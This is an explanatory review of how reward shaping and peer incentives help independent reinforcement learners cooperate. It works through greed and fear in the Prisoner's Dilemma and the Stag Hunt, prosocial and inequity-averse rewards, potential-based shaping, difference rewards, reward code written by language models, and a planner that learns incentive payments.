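# Central Reward Shaping and Peer Incentives for Cooperation Among Independent Learners

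## What problem do reward shaping and peer incentives try to solve?

When agents each learn only from their own reward, they often settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off than they could have been. Reward shaping and peer incentives are two families of methods for getting such agents to cooperate. In reward shaping, a central designer outside the game changes the reward signal that the agents learn from. With peer incentives, one agent in the game gives another a reward or penalty.

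### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes part of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's policy gives each available action a probability, based on what the agent has observed. Training aims to increase the agent's return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less.

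The standard model of several agents sharing an environment is a Markov game. In each state, all the agents act, and their joint action determines the probability of each next state and the reward each agent receives. Each agent has its own reward function and may see only part of the state. An agent's extrinsic reward is the reward it receives from the environment, before any designer or peer adds to it. Social welfare is the sum of all agents' extrinsic rewards.

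A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The definition does not require the outcome to be good for any agent.

An independent learner updates its policy from its own experience and reward, treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017, *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*). But the other agents are learning too. As their policies change, the same action in the same state can bring a different reward and lead to a different next state, and the learner's best response changes as well. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that it gets worse the less the agents know about one another's policies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025)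 explains that an agent's expected return can change even when its own policy doesn't, so the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms no longer hold.

Non-stationarity is an obstacle, but removing it would not produce cooperation. Peysakhovich and Lerer treat non-stationarity as largely separate from the game-theoretic problem. If independent learners converge to deterministic policies, they have reached a Nash equilibrium, but it may be a bad one, and some games have no good equilibrium.

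### Greed, fear and two small games

In the simplest setting, two agents each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff of R, and if both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (for sucker).

In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) measure the reasons to defect with two differences. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the loss an agent avoids by defecting against a defector. They define a game as a social dilemma if R is larger than P, S and the average of T and S, and at least one of greed and fear is above zero.

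Two games carry most of the argument about incentives.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed | Fear | Equilibria in deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Both defect |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | −6 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 7 | Both hunt, or both forage |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if its partner cooperates. If its partner defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore dominates, meaning it is the better action whatever the partner does. With these payoffs, the advantage is exactly 1 in both cases, so an agent's beliefs about its partner don't affect how much it expects to gain by defecting. Each switch to defection also reduces the partner's payoff by 3, and social welfare drops from 6 when both cooperate to 4 when one defects and 2 when both do.

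The Stag Hunt payoffs come from *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021). Two agents each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them, and foraging for mushrooms, which an agent can do alone. Hunting together pays 2 each, foraging pays 1 whatever the other agent does, and an agent that hunts alone is injured and gets −6. Hunting is the cooperative action. Mutual hunting is an equilibrium because an agent that switches to foraging loses 1. It is also the prosocial equilibrium, the one with the highest social welfare. Mutual foraging is an equilibrium too, because an agent that switches to hunting alone loses 7.

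Whether an agent should hunt depends on the probability p that its partner hunts. Hunting earns 2p − 6(1 − p) = 8p − 6 on average and foraging earns 1, so hunting does at least as well only if p is 7/8 or more. If the partner hunts four times out of five, the agent still earns more on average by foraging.

In any game of this kind, the expected payoff from defecting minus the expected payoff from cooperating is p × greed + (1 − p) × fear. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this difference is 1 for every p. In the Stag Hunt, it is 7 − 8p, which is zero when p = 7/8.

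### Why learners end up foraging

Game theorists have a name for the pull of the safe option. One equilibrium risk-dominates another if the agents stand to lose more by deviating from it alone, and the usual measure multiplies the two agents' losses together. For mutual hunting the product is 1 × 1 = 1, for mutual foraging 7 × 7 = 49. So hunting pays more and foraging is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions, this amounts to asking whether the threshold for p lies above one half. (A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer's paper gives the direction the wrong way round, though their main argument does not depend on it.)

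Risk dominance matters for learning because it tracks an equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting policies from which learning ends at that equilibrium. Peysakhovich and Lerer show this with a simple model. Each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, takes the better action given that belief, and then adjusts the belief towards what the partner did. If both beliefs start above 7/8, both agents hunt, become more confident that the other will hunt, and keep hunting. If both start below 7/8, they settle on foraging in the same way. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends on the details of the learning rule.

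Suppose the two starting beliefs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Out of 64 cases, both beliefs exceed 7/8 in 1, both fall short in 49, and the other 14 are undecided. The two risk products have the same ratio of 1 to 49, because both calculations square the same two losses.

Early experience pushes reinforcement learners the same way, even if they hold no explicit beliefs. An untrained agent picks its actions more or less at random. Against a partner that hunts half the time, hunting earns −2 on average and foraging earns 1, so both agents learn to forage before either has had much chance to find out what hunting together earns. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate what each action will earn, from 1,024 random starting points. Without any added incentive, 8.6% of the runs ended in mutual hunting. Raising the payoff for hunting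 alone to −2, which lowers the threshold to 3/4, increased that share to 25.4%. With a payoff of −10, where the threshold is 11/12, no runs ended in mutual hunting.

### Creating an equilibrium or selecting one

Cooperation fails in the two games for different reasons, and an incentive that fixes one may not help in the other. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has no cooperative equilibrium. Even if two learners start out cooperating, either can discover by chance that defecting earns 1 more, and its algorithm will then reinforce defection. An incentive has to create a cooperative equilibrium by changing the payoffs. The Stag Hunt already has one, so the problem is selection, and the incentive only has to get the learners into that equilibrium's basin of attraction.

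Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when greed is zero or less, and mutual defection is one when fear is zero or more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, fining an agent 2 for exploiting a cooperator lowers T from 4 to 2 and greed to −1, so mutual cooperation becomes stable. Fear is still 1, so mutual defection is stable too. The game is now a Stag Hunt with a threshold of one half, the same version that Baumann and colleagues use in their experiments. The fine creates a cooperative equilibrium but doesn't ensure that the agents select it. To make cooperation the better action whatever the partner does, an incentive must also push fear below zero.

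The distinction also affects how long an incentive must last. If the incentive created the cooperative equilibrium, withdrawing it normally brings back the temptation to defect. If it only helped the learners select an equilibrium that already existed, the designer or the peers can stop providing it once the learners are well inside that equilibrium's basin of attraction.

However, agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and can base their moves on past ones can threaten to punish defection. Grim Trigger, for example, cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. With the payoffs above, two Grim Trigger agents are in a cooperative equilibrium if a reward in the next round counts for at least a third as much as a reward now. Part of the problem is then getting learners to select a cooperative equilibrium, which is hard because always defecting is still an equilibrium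 too. In a companion paper, *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) report that always defecting can attract learners more robustly than the cooperative policies do, even when agents remember only one round.

### Dilemmas that unfold over time

In richer environments, cooperation is a whole policy, such as harvesting slowly, rather than a single action, and an agent has to learn that policy before it can choose it. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) trained cooperative and defecting policies and estimated a payoff matrix from their results against each other. In one of its games, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey and earn a larger reward if both are close by at the capture. Depending on the settings, the estimated payoffs were those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt, or Chicken,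 which has greed but no fear.

Three environments of this sequential kind come up again and again in work on incentives.

In Cleanup, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, but waste builds up in a separate body of water and slows apple growth until it stops. Some agent has to leave the apples to clean the water, which helps everyone but earns the cleaner no direct reward.

In Harvest, agents also earn a reward of 1 per apple, and apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. If the agents pick every apple in an area, none grow back there for the rest of the episode. Picking fast therefore earns each agent more reward in the short term but reduces what the group can earn later.

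In Coin, two agents (four in some versions) each have a colour. An agent earns 1 for picking up a coin of any colour, but if the coin has another agent's colour, the other agent loses 2.

Independent learners do badly in all three games. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest with a standard algorithm, each agent learning from its own reward. The groups did not reach socially good outcomes in either game, even though the agents could fine one another with a punishment beam. In Coin, Lerer and Peysakhovich's selfishly trained agents learned to grab every coin they could reach.

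In *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), agents that learned from their own reward had much lower returns than agents that learned from a common reward, the group's total. With individual rewards, the mean return was 0 in Cleanup, 67 in an open-field version of Harvest and 39 in Coin. With a common reward, it was 970, 420 and 164. The paper's main training curves come from agents that share one policy network, so the exact gaps may not carry over to agents with separate networks.

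Greed and fear also apply to these larger groups. Hughes and colleagues use a Schelling diagram, which plots the reward a player would get from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. Fear means that defecting brings a higher reward than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it does so when many others cooperate.

Papers disagree about which environments have greed and which have fear. The diagrams of Guo and colleagues show greed in Cleanup, where apples grow only once three agents are cleaning and any further agent does better in the field. They show only fear in Coin and Harvest, where cooperating is the better choice if everyone else cooperates. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, treat Coin and Harvest as Prisoner's Dilemmas, which have both greed and fear.

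The scores in Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coin tournament support Altmann and colleagues. These scores imply payoffs of about R = 68, S = −56, T = 109 and P = 2, so greed is 41 and fear is 58. Guo and colleagues similarly trained cooperators on shared reward and defectors on individual reward, so the disagreement probably comes from differences between the versions of the game or between the policies that training happened to produce. For example, in the version used in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent gets only 0.2 for taking a coin of the other colour. Success in "Coin" can therefore mean creating an equilibrium in one paper and selecting an existing one in another.

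### Three questions that separate the approaches

Three questions sort the methods: who chooses the incentive, who bears its cost, and whether an agent can refuse it.

In central reward shaping, the designer decides how to change the agents' rewards, and the agents have no say. The designer may give up something to supply the extra reward, take it from some agents to give to others, or add it without anyone losing anything. Wang and colleagues object to the agents' lack of choice, arguing that this kind of shaping rests on the strong assumption that somebody has the power to make agents care about each other's rewards.

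With peer incentives, the agents themselves choose whether to change one another's rewards. In gifting, for instance, an agent has an extra action, which it can choose to use, that gives reward to others, often out of its own. The recipient usually can't refuse a reward or avoid a penalty once another agent has sent it, so it has less say than the word "peer" suggests. Contracts are binding agreements to transfer reward under stated conditions, and any party can refuse one before agreeing to it but not afterwards.

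Some methods fall between central reward shaping and peer incentives. In Altmann and colleagues' method, agents pass reward information to their neighbours and adjust their rewards accordingly, but they follow a protocol that a designer wrote in advance.

An incentive's cost and an agent's ability to refuse it both depend on whether the incentive rewrites the agent's training signal or pays the agent something it already values. Hughes and colleagues rewrite the signal. Their agents learn from a "subjective" reward, which is the extrinsic reward minus penalties for earning more or less than the others. The agents don't transfer apples to one another, and each learns to pursue something different from the environment's reward. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a separate principal offers payments to self-interested agents in the game Coin. The agents still maximise their own reward,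 and the principal learns which payments raise the total.

Reward shaping and incentive payments can look identical inside the learning algorithm, because either may simply add a number to the reward. Suppose that cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma brings an extra 1.5. Cooperation then earns 4.5 against a cooperator, compared with 4 for defection, and 1.5 against a defector, compared with 1 for defection, so it dominates. A designer who adds the 1.5 to the training signal spends nothing but needs control over how the agents train. Someone who pays the 1.5 to each agent doesn't need that control, but owes 3 for every round in which both cooperate while the offer stands. Mutual cooperation gives a social welfare of 6 in both cases, because social welfare counts only rewards from the environment.

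## What happens when a designer fixes the agents' rewards in advance?

The simplest approach for a central designer is to write a reward formula before training starts and have each agent learn from its output. The formula stays fixed, whereas a planning agent adjusts its incentives while the agents learn. The agents remain independent learners, and only the reward each one tries to increase is different.

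Designers commonly use four kinds of formula: the group's total reward, a penalty for unequal rewards, a bonus for reaching promising states, and a reward for what each agent adds to the total. Some change which outcomes are equilibria, while others change only how easily the agents learn.

### Paying every agent the group's total

Peysakhovich and Lerer call an agent prosocial if it also cares about its partner's reward. If the two agents' extrinsic rewards are R₁ and R₂, a prosocial agent 1 learns from

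U₁ = (1 − w)R₁ + wR₂

where w is the weight on the partner's reward. A selfish agent has w = 0. With w = 1/2, the agent learns from half of the summed reward, and halving a reward doesn't change which policy earns the most of it. Weights between 0 and 1/2 give partial reward sharing.

In the Stag Hunt from the previous section, two agents earn a total of 4 if both hunt and 2 if both forage. If only one hunts, the total is −6 + 1 = −5. Suppose each agent receives the total as its reward. Mutual hunting is still an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to foraging lowers its reward from 4 to −5. Mutual foraging is also an equilibrium, because switching to hunting lowers the reward from 2 to −5.

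The summed reward does change how confident an agent must be that its partner will hunt before it hunts too. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting earns 4p − 5(1 − p) = 9p − 5 on average, and foraging earns −5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 7p. Hunting does at least as well when p is 7/16 or more, half the original threshold of 7/8. An agent that forages while its partner hunts now shares the penalty for the partner's injury.

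With the threshold below one half, mutual hunting becomes the risk-dominant equilibrium. Early learning now favours hunting too, because against an untrained partner that hunts half the time, hunting earns −0.5 and foraging −1.5.

The belief model from the previous section shows how far the basins of attraction move. In the table, as before, each agent's starting belief is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

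| Agents learning from the summed reward | Both start by hunting | Both start by foraging | Depends on the learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.6% | 76.6% | 21.9% |
| One | 7.0% | 38.3% | 54.7% |
| Both | 31.6% | 19.1% | 49.2% |

For any weight w, the threshold in this game is 7(1 − w)/8. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the threshold falls as w rises in every game with the structure of a Stag Hunt. They still advise against weights above 1/2, because an agent with a higher weight may give up more of its own reward than its partner gains.

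The summed reward has a stronger effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The total is 6 if both agents cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating therefore adds 2 whatever the partner does, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. This works only if both agents learn from the total. If only one does, it cooperates and earns 0 from the environment, while its selfish partner defects and earns 4.

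In general, if every agent receives the sum of all agents' rewards, the outcome with the highest social welfare is an equilibrium, because no agent can raise a total that is already at its maximum. Worse outcomes can also be equilibria if several agents must change their actions together to improve the total, as with mutual foraging.

### Prosocial learners in experiments

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the idea in 2017 with agents that adjusted their action probabilities directly by policy gradient. In the two-agent Stag Hunt, they fixed the payoff at 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging, and varied the penalty for hunting alone. Selfish pairs did badly when the penalty was large. Making both agents prosocial led more pairs to hunt, and making only one prosocial worked almost as well. When only one agent is prosocial, the belief model leaves the outcome undetermined in more than half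 of the cases, and many of those cases seem to have ended in hunting with these learners.

With five agents, the benefit of making one prosocial depended on its position in the network. Each agent chose one action and played it against all of its neighbours. In a star network, where four agents are connected only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group hunted. In a fully connected network, making one agent prosocial had little influence.

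Prosocial rewards also failed in a weak-link game, even when all five agents had them. Each agent chose an effort level e from 0 to 5 and received A × (the lowest effort in the group) − e, where A is a multiplier. The group does best if everyone chooses 5. But if all five agents choose 2, an agent that moves to 3 alone reduces both its own reward and the group's total by 1, because the lowest effort is still 2. Even a prosocial agent therefore has no reason to move. Over 100 runs per setting, the agents coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium even with a high multiplier.

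The researchers then trained pairs of agents in games that unfold over time, including three on a 5 × 5 grid. In one, a plant was worth 1 to an agent that picked it young, but 2 to both agents if either picked it mature. In another, the agents received 5 each for stepping on a stag together, and an agent that did so alone received a penalty. Training lasted 200,000 episodes in both. Having one prosocial agent in the pair improved results in the plant game but made little difference in the stag game.

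Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute the gap to the outcomes untrained agents reach by chance. An agent wandering at random will sometimes pick a mature plant, and once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait. But the stag chases the nearest agent, so that agent usually meets it alone and learns to avoid it. In a variant where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt, even with moderate penalties, because they so rarely reached it together, and a better threshold doesn't help agents that never experience the cooperative outcome.

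### Penalising unequal rewards

Hughes and colleagues took their penalties for earning less or more than the others, known as inequity aversion, from a 1999 model of human fairness by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In a group of N agents, agent i has extrinsic reward rᵢ and learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other agents j. The coefficient α sets the penalty for being behind, which the researchers compare to envy. The coefficient β sets the penalty for being ahead, which they compare to guilt.

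The two coefficients have different effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that exploits a cooperator earns 4 while its partner earns 0, so guilt reduces its reward to 4 − 4β. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 with no penalty, so it becomes an equilibrium once β reaches 1/4. Guilt therefore turns the game into a Stag Hunt, in which mutual defection is still an equilibrium because both agents earn the same.

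Envy makes this game worse. A lone cooperator's reward falls from 0 to −4α, so fear rises from 1 to 1 + 4α, while greed doesn't change. Envy can help only if agents can act against those ahead of them. Cleanup and Harvest allow this, because each agent can fire a beam that lowers its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

Hughes and colleagues had to adapt the formula to games that last many steps, because two agents that earn the same amount overall rarely collect their apples at the same moment. Their version compares running totals of reward, which every agent can see. At each step, an agent's total shrinks by a fixed factor and then increases by the reward it has just received. One apple therefore affects the penalties for many steps, so the coefficients can't be compared with those in the one-shot game. The strongest results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05.

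When all five agents in a Cleanup group had the guilt penalty, two of them consistently cleaned the water and the group's return was high. Cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to reduce that penalty, because it creates apples for others to collect. Envy did not help in this game, since fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning any more attractive.

In Harvest, the pattern was reversed. Guilt brought only a small improvement even when all five agents had it, whereas one envious agent was enough to make the group harvest sustainably. With α = 5, an agent that is 10 behind one other agent loses 12.5 at every step while the gap lasts, so giving up 1 to issue a fine is a small loss by comparison. The envious agent fines others just when they are over-harvesting, and they learn to stop.

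However, each fine lowers social welfare by 51, the value of 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues report that fines consumed a huge share of what the Harvest groups gained. Guilt avoids this loss, but most of the group needs to have it, because selfish agents can exploit guilty ones.

A further test suggests that much of the benefit came from the timing of the penalties. When the researchers delayed them, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup and envy no longer helped in Harvest. A learner has trouble connecting over-harvesting with damage that comes much later, and with an immediate penalty it doesn't have to make that connection.

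### Bonuses that leave the equilibria unchanged

A designer may want to give agents earlier feedback without changing what they ultimately pursue. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential-based shaping for this purpose in 1999, for a single agent. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, as a rough guess of how promising the state is. When play moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

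F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the amount by which a reward counts for less with each step of delay. In Cleanup, for example, the potential could rise as the water gets cleaner. An agent would then earn a bonus as soon as it cleaned and lose it again if the waste came back.

The bonuses over an episode add up to a total that depends only on the starting state. Suppose there is no discounting and an agent passes through states with potentials of 2, 5, 3 and finally 0, since the potential must be zero where the episode ends. Its bonuses are +3, −2 and −3, which add up to −2. Any other route from the same starting state gives the same total, because each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the first, which is subtracted. With discounting, the discounted total is still −Φ(starting state).

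Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. The argument carries over to several agents. If the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent faces a single-agent problem, so the bonus doesn't change its best responses. Nash equilibria depend only on best responses, so the set of equilibria doesn't change either, even if each agent has a different potential.

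Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko published this result for many agents in 2011. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved it by another method and added the converse that a bonus based on the states before and after a move may change the equilibria of some game if it does not have this form.

The theorem also means that potential-based shaping cannot remove a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents choose once, in the starting state, and then the game ends. Whatever they choose, the bonus is −Φ(starting state), so all four payoffs change by the same amount. Greed and fear both remain 1, and the threshold in the one-shot Stag Hunt remains 7/8 for the same reason.

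In games with several states, the bonuses can still affect which equilibrium the agents learn. Lu and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora about Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Wiewiora showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the algorithm with different value estimates. It therefore changes the learners' starting point, while the summed reward moves the boundary between two basins of attraction. In a Stag Hunt on a grid, a potential that rises as both agents approach the stag might start them in the basin that leads to cooperation, but a poorly chosen potential could start them in the other one.

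This kind of help is also possible in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because the game already has cooperative equilibria. The hard part for the designer is knowing enough about the game to choose a useful potential.

Recent work loosens the conditions for preserving equilibria. *MARS-RA* (2026) uses potentials based on estimates of each agent's contribution. These estimates change during training, but the paper relies on a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that the equilibria still stay the same. *ARMS* (2026) proves that in games without chance events, equilibria are preserved if the old and new rewards are "total-order equivalent", which roughly means that they rank the possible courses of play the same way. In games with chance events, matching rankings are not enough because agents must compare average rewards. Both guarantees prevent a badly designed bonus from removing a good equilibrium,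 but they also preserve mutual defection in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Credit in larger groups

Giving every agent the group's total reward can change the equilibria, but the total becomes harder to learn from as the group grows. It doesn't separate the effect of an agent's own action from the effects of the other agents' actions. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

Suppose that the behaviour of each of N agents adds an independent, equally variable amount to the total. Each agent then accounts for 1/N of the variation, which is half in a pair, an eighth in a group of eight and 1% in a group of a hundred. To detect the effect of its own action as reliably in a larger group, an agent needs more trials, in proportion to N.

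Hughes and colleagues give this as one reason for not training on the joint reward. They warn that agents get credit for rewards they did nothing to earn, that this problem gets worse as agents are added, and that some agents become lazy. Yet the problem is not always severe in small groups. In the SocialJax experiments described earlier, a common reward worked far better than individual rewards, though the agents shared a policy network.

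Difference rewards address the problem by paying each agent only for what it adds. If G(s, a) is the group's reward when the agents take the joint action a in state s, agent i receives

Dᵢ = G(s, a) − G(s, a with agent i's action replaced by cᵢ)

where cᵢ is a default action, such as doing nothing. If the group earns 10 and would have earned 7 without the agent's action, the agent gets 3. If a teammate was already doing the same job, the agent gets 0.

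The subtracted term doesn't depend on agent i's action. In a one-shot game, changing that action therefore changes Dᵢ and the summed reward by the same amount, so both have the same equilibria. In the Stag Hunt with foraging as the default, hunting earns 4 − (−5) = 9 if the partner hunts and −5 − 2 = −7 if the partner forages, while foraging always earns 0. The threshold is again 7/16. Difference rewards remove noise caused by the other agents' contributions, but they make cooperation no more attractive than the summed reward does.

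In *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) compared difference rewards with the plain shared reward for independent learners. In one task, agents spread out over a 10 × 10 grid to cover landmarks. In the other, predators tried to keep a randomly moving prey in sight. The researchers trained groups of up to eight agents, with ten runs per setting. Agents with exact difference rewards kept learning good policies as the groups grew, while those with the shared reward fell behind. When a neural network estimated the reward function, the results stayed close to those with exact difference rewards in the predator task but worsened in the landmark task as agents were added.

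Castellini and colleagues also offer a proof that their difference rewards lead to the same kind of optimum as the shared reward, but it has a gap in games that last several steps. The term subtracted at a later step depends on the state at that step, which the agent's earlier actions helped bring about. In Cleanup, for example, cleaning produces no apples immediately, so it earns no difference reward. When other agents later collect the extra apples, those apples count in both the shared reward and the subtracted term, so they cancel. The cleaner gets almost nothing for cleaning, much as it did with its individual reward, and the dilemma returns. The problem doesn't show up in the two test tasks because they score the agents' positions at every step.

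To credit cleaning properly, the designer would have to work out how the rest of the episode would have gone without it. Even a one-step version of this calculation needs either the full reward function or a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and replay it.

Moghaddasi (2026) built such a simulator for *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*. Eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) fight a randomly spreading fire on a 64 × 64 grid. To compute the difference reward, the simulator replays each step with the same random events but without one agent's firefighting action, then credits that agent with the burning its action prevented. Moghaddasi trained the agents eight times with each type of reward and tested them on thirty new fires.

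| Reward used in training | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% |
| Local reward for treating cells at or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
| Credit estimated by a neural network | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat each alternative in all eight paired runs. The local reward also gives each agent its own feedback, so individual feedback alone accounts for only about a third of the difference reward's improvement over the shared reward. The rest came from measuring what each action prevented. However, the agents shared one policy network and trained with a central network that took the whole fire as input, so the result does not directly show how much independent learners would gain.

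The estimated credit failed even though four of the networks that produced it could predict more than 90% of the variation in the team's return. The credit they gave to single actions was 9 to 42 times too large. A technical limit also caused half of the policies trained on this credit to stop changing. When Moghaddasi removed the limit, they still did worse than policies trained on the shared reward.

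Replay requires the same random events to occur in both versions of a step. In a test under an earlier version of the rules, separate random draws made the variance of the credit 934 times larger. Cleanup needs credit over long horizons, and replaying to the end of an episode is harder still. Even 256 replays per action, which Moghaddasi tried for one network, left too much noise to tell which of an agent's actions were better.

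The designer must also choose a default action. An established alternative is to average over the actions that the agent's current policy might have chosen. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) instead draws the default from the agent's own past actions and estimates the counterfactual with a central network, which avoids extra simulation but depends on the network's accuracy. In teams of language models, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one agent, scores the team's answer again and credits the agent with the difference. This needs only a few extra evaluations per prompt because the team produces an answer that an evaluator can score.

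### Reward functions written by language models

All of these formulas require the designer to choose something, such as a potential, a default action or a pair of coefficients. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that designers could instead describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language and have a large language model turn it into reward code. One of its examples is that robots should work together efficiently without colliding. But a description like this doesn't specify how much delay is acceptable to avoid a collision, and the generated code has to assign numbers to delays and collisions.

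In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) tested generated rewards in Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare and deliver soups. Both agents receive a reward of 20 for each delivery and nothing for the steps leading up to it. A language model wrote programs that gave each agent extra rewards for progress on those steps. Automatic checks rejected programs that failed to run properly, gave inconsistent outputs or exceeded set bounds.

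The search ran for two generations of four programs in each of four kitchens. The researchers trained a new pair of agents with each valid program, then scored the pair only on the reward for delivered soups, so a program couldn't raise its score by giving easy bonuses. The language model also received measurements of how the two agents' actions and bonuses were related, which it could use to write the next four programs.

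| Kitchen | Delivery reward only | Best program, generation 1 | Best program, generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

Scores rose in every kitchen, and proportionally most in Coordination Ring, where agents have to move around a loop without blocking each other. Urgun and Gungor report a nearly 12-fold rise in deliveries there, but their table shows an increase from 0.15 to 7.65, which is 51-fold. The 0.15 is probably a misprint for 0.65, which would give the reported increase and, at 20 points per delivery, match the baseline score of 13.

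These results show that generated bonuses can help agents that would otherwise rarely receive a reward. They are weaker evidence that language models can replace human reward designers, because the comparison was with the delivery reward alone, not with bonuses written by a person. The winning programs were also the best of several, and the reported spread covers evaluation episodes rather than repeated training runs, so some of the gain may come from picking a lucky run.

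Overcooked is not a social dilemma either, because the agents already share one reward and neither can gain at the other's expense. The generated code only has to make good play easier to find. In Cleanup, the designer would have to score each program on social welfare, and a successful program would have to make cleaning worthwhile for the agent that does it.

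## Can a designer learn which incentives to pay while the agents are learning?

A fixed reward formula needs good numbers before training starts. A planning agent, or planner, is a central designer that learns those numbers by observing the agents and adjusting their incentives as they train. After each round, a simple planner built by Baumann and colleagues sees what every agent did and gives each one a payment, which can be negative. Agent i then learns from its extrinsic reward plus the payment, rᵢ + rᵢᵖ.

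The planner tries to maximise social welfare. If it could pay any amount, it could give each agent the sum of the other agents' rewards, and each would learn from the group's total reward, as in the previous section. Much smaller payments can be enough, but the planner has to find them.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning struggles

Ordinary reinforcement learning works badly for a planner because the planner's payments don't affect welfare in the round in which it makes them. If two agents have just defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, social welfare is 2 whether the planner pays them nothing, rewards them or fines them. The gradient of social welfare with respect to the planner's parameters is therefore zero. Payments affect welfare only by changing what the agents learn, and so how they act later.

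*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows how much trouble this causes. In the paper's Escape Room game, an agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, but only if a set number of other agents pull a lever. Each agent that pulls it loses 1. The planner can add up to 2 to any agent's reward, which is enough to make pulling the lever worthwhile. Yet when an ordinary reinforcement learner acted as the planner, only one of eight runs succeeded, and that run had the same random seed as the earlier search for good settings.

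Such a planner can learn only by coincidence. Its algorithm connects a payment with its benefit only if the payment changes the agents' behaviour in one episode and the planner makes the same payment again in a later episode, when the benefit appears.

### Looking one update ahead

Baumann and colleagues solve this by building the agents' next learning step into the planner's objective. They assume that each agent changes its policy parameters θᵢ by gradient ascent:

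Δθᵢ = ηᵢ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Vᵢᵖ)

Here ηᵢ is the agent's step size, Vᵢ its expected extrinsic return, Vᵢᵖ the payments it can expect, and ∇ᵢ the gradient with respect to θᵢ. The planner then tries to maximise social welfare V after these updates rather than before them. If the updates are small, welfare after them is approximately

V(θ₁, …, θ_N) + Σ (Δθᵢ)ᵀ∇ᵢV

The planner's parameters θₚ have no effect on the first term. They affect the second only through the payments inside Δθᵢ. The planner's own update is therefore

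Δθₚ = ηₚ Σ ηᵢ(∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ∇ᵢV

The factor ∇ᵢV shows which changes in agent i's policy would raise social welfare, and ∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ shows how a change in the payments would alter the agent's next update. The planner multiplies the two to find which payments would push the agent towards policies with higher social welfare.

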